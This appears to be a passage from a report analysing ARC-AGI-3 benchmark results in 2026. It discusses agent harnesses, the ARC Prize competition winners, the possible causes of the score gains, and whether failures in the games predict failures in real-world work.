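Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues present in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, comes closer to a targeted repair. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, up from 13.33% with the official harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99% with Schema.

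These scores are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80% with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The harness also gives the model code tools and a full history, so the gain may come from those rather than from testing theories. In Han and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% with pictures, notes and access to old frames, so it could evidently form accurate theories without a harness that made it write them as programs.

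### The ARC Prize 2026 competition

The competition runs entries without internet access on limited hardware, so they can't use the leading commercial models. According to *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), the competition uses 110 hidden games, half of which determine the public leaderboard.

Scores were still very low at the end of June, when Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports that its own agent scored 16.53%, 13.7 times the milestone winner's score, which puts Tufa Labs at about 1.2%. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%. No one won the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

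*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. This doesn't show that the system is better than the winner, whose 72.56% is a final result. The system uses an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit on one graphics card, and has nine hours for all the games. It tests ideas about the rules with short series of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which it can still read after the earlier conversation is gone.

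Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design, computation and training rather than to any single component. These include a faster way of running the model and, in one of the selected submissions, a switch after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the choices help only indirectly. For example, running the model faster means it can finish more games before time runs out, but doesn't improve its reasoning on each move.

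The June winners gave simpler explanations. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* reports that Tufa Labs credited better base models and the use of images, and found that handmade tools made its agent worse. The third-placed entrant's best run had all its extra components switched off. But their agents were completing very little at the time, so the things that helped them may not be what separates agents that score above 70%.

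### Why the scores rose

The Standard harness provides only minimal memory features, so better memory features can't explain much of the rise seen with it. But a model can use those minimal features better by taking better notes. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game, and dense notes should preserve more of its reasoning when the harness discards the rest.

The kind of memory involved also matters. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), the model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8% of the levels in a series of ARC-AGI-3 games on its own and 65.8% with the Prime Agent harness. Wiping what the harness had kept from earlier games made no difference. The harness therefore helped by changing how the agent played each game, which can include remembering earlier moves in that game.

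A harness alone isn't enough, though. Prime Agent did very well on the public games with a leading commercial model, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports that early versions with open models scored at most 0.27% in the competition. They kept resetting the game without finding a goal. The competition's hidden games and hardware limits also made the task harder, so the weaker model may account for only part of the difference.

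Practice on similar games is the hardest explanation to assess. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* trained a model on all 25 public games to predict what each action would do, but its agent scored only 0.20% on the hidden games. That score is only weak evidence that practice doesn't carry over, because the scoring formula gives very little credit for early levels. If every game had six levels, an agent that finished the first level in 40% of the games and no other levels, using three times the baseline number of actions, would score 0.21%.

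The same researchers also tested agents on public games that they had left out of training. A search program finished the first level within 380 actions in 13% of runs. Adding the trained model raised this to 19%, and the full agent, which kept learning as it played, reached 40%. For this agent, learning during the game seems to have mattered more than earlier practice. A large language model might benefit much more from practising on thousands of lookalike games.

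General improvement probably explains a large part of the rise. Scores went up for models from several companies and for open models running on a single graphics card. Claude Opus 5 also did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on both ARC-AGI-3 and the text games of *DiG-bench*. Narrow practice on coloured grids would not explain why it did better on both, although two models are too few for a firm conclusion.

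Practice on a game can also improve a model's general ability. In *lmgame-Bench*, training on Sokoban made a model better at online shopping, so training on similar games could have taught the newer models something useful elsewhere.

### Whether the same failures appear in real work

When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize (2026) presented the low scores as a sign of a wider gap between AI that can follow instructions and AI that can explore, learn and adapt in unfamiliar situations. If that is right, agents should fail in real work in the same ways they fail in the games.

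OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. This seems to be a counterexample, but a mathematical problem comes with a stated goal and rules, while an ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover them. The model could be excellent at the first kind of task and poor at the second.

OpenAI says the score was low because the harness discarded reasoning that OpenAI's products keep. This is a more serious problem for the claim, because any failures this caused should be less common in real work with those products. ARC Prize's spring diagnoses may therefore predict failures in agents that manage memory poorly better than they predict failures in the products people use.

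BuilderBench partly supports the claim, but it is also a simulation. The evidence from real work is mostly of successes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped engineers with software migrations that would not otherwise have been feasible, and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Mowshowitz finds Claude Fable 5.2 no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

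This fits the idea that ARC-AGI-3 measures something useful for long, unfamiliar jobs, but it doesn't test the diagnoses, because a list of successes doesn't show how often the models fail or why. To test the diagnoses directly, researchers could take models from the same month and label their failures in ARC-AGI-3 and in recorded debugging jobs, with a different group labeling each set and neither group seeing the other's labels. If a diagnosis holds outside the games, a model that sticks with false theories in ARC-AGI-3 should also keep editing the wrong file after its tests have contradicted its explanation of the bug. The researchers could then tell the model to list a rival explanation before each action, and see whether this helps in both the games and the debugging jobs.

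### What a near-perfect score shows

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of *artificial general intelligence*, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It cautions that the games have a narrow scope and format, and that their rules and goals are fixed, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Real work is more complicated and often has no clear end.

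It is also unclear whether the skill would survive small changes to the games. The semi-private results partly address this, because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of 55 unpublished games and so can't have succeeded just by memorising solutions to the public ones. The competition results support the same conclusion, since those games are also hidden.

But hidden games test only the kinds of change their designers included. All the ARC-AGI-3 games come from the same foundation, use the same grid and wait for the player between turns. GPT-6.2 Astra's score also falls from 100% to 70.3% without its provider adapter, and Gemini 4 Argon's falls from 97.5% to 49.8%, even though the games are the same.

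According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. To measure how robust the current skill is, which harder tasks won't show, a tester could keep the existing games and make one action in twenty fail at random, or let objects move while the agent is thinking. People would have to play the altered games too, since a drop in the agent's score means little if human scores fall just as far.
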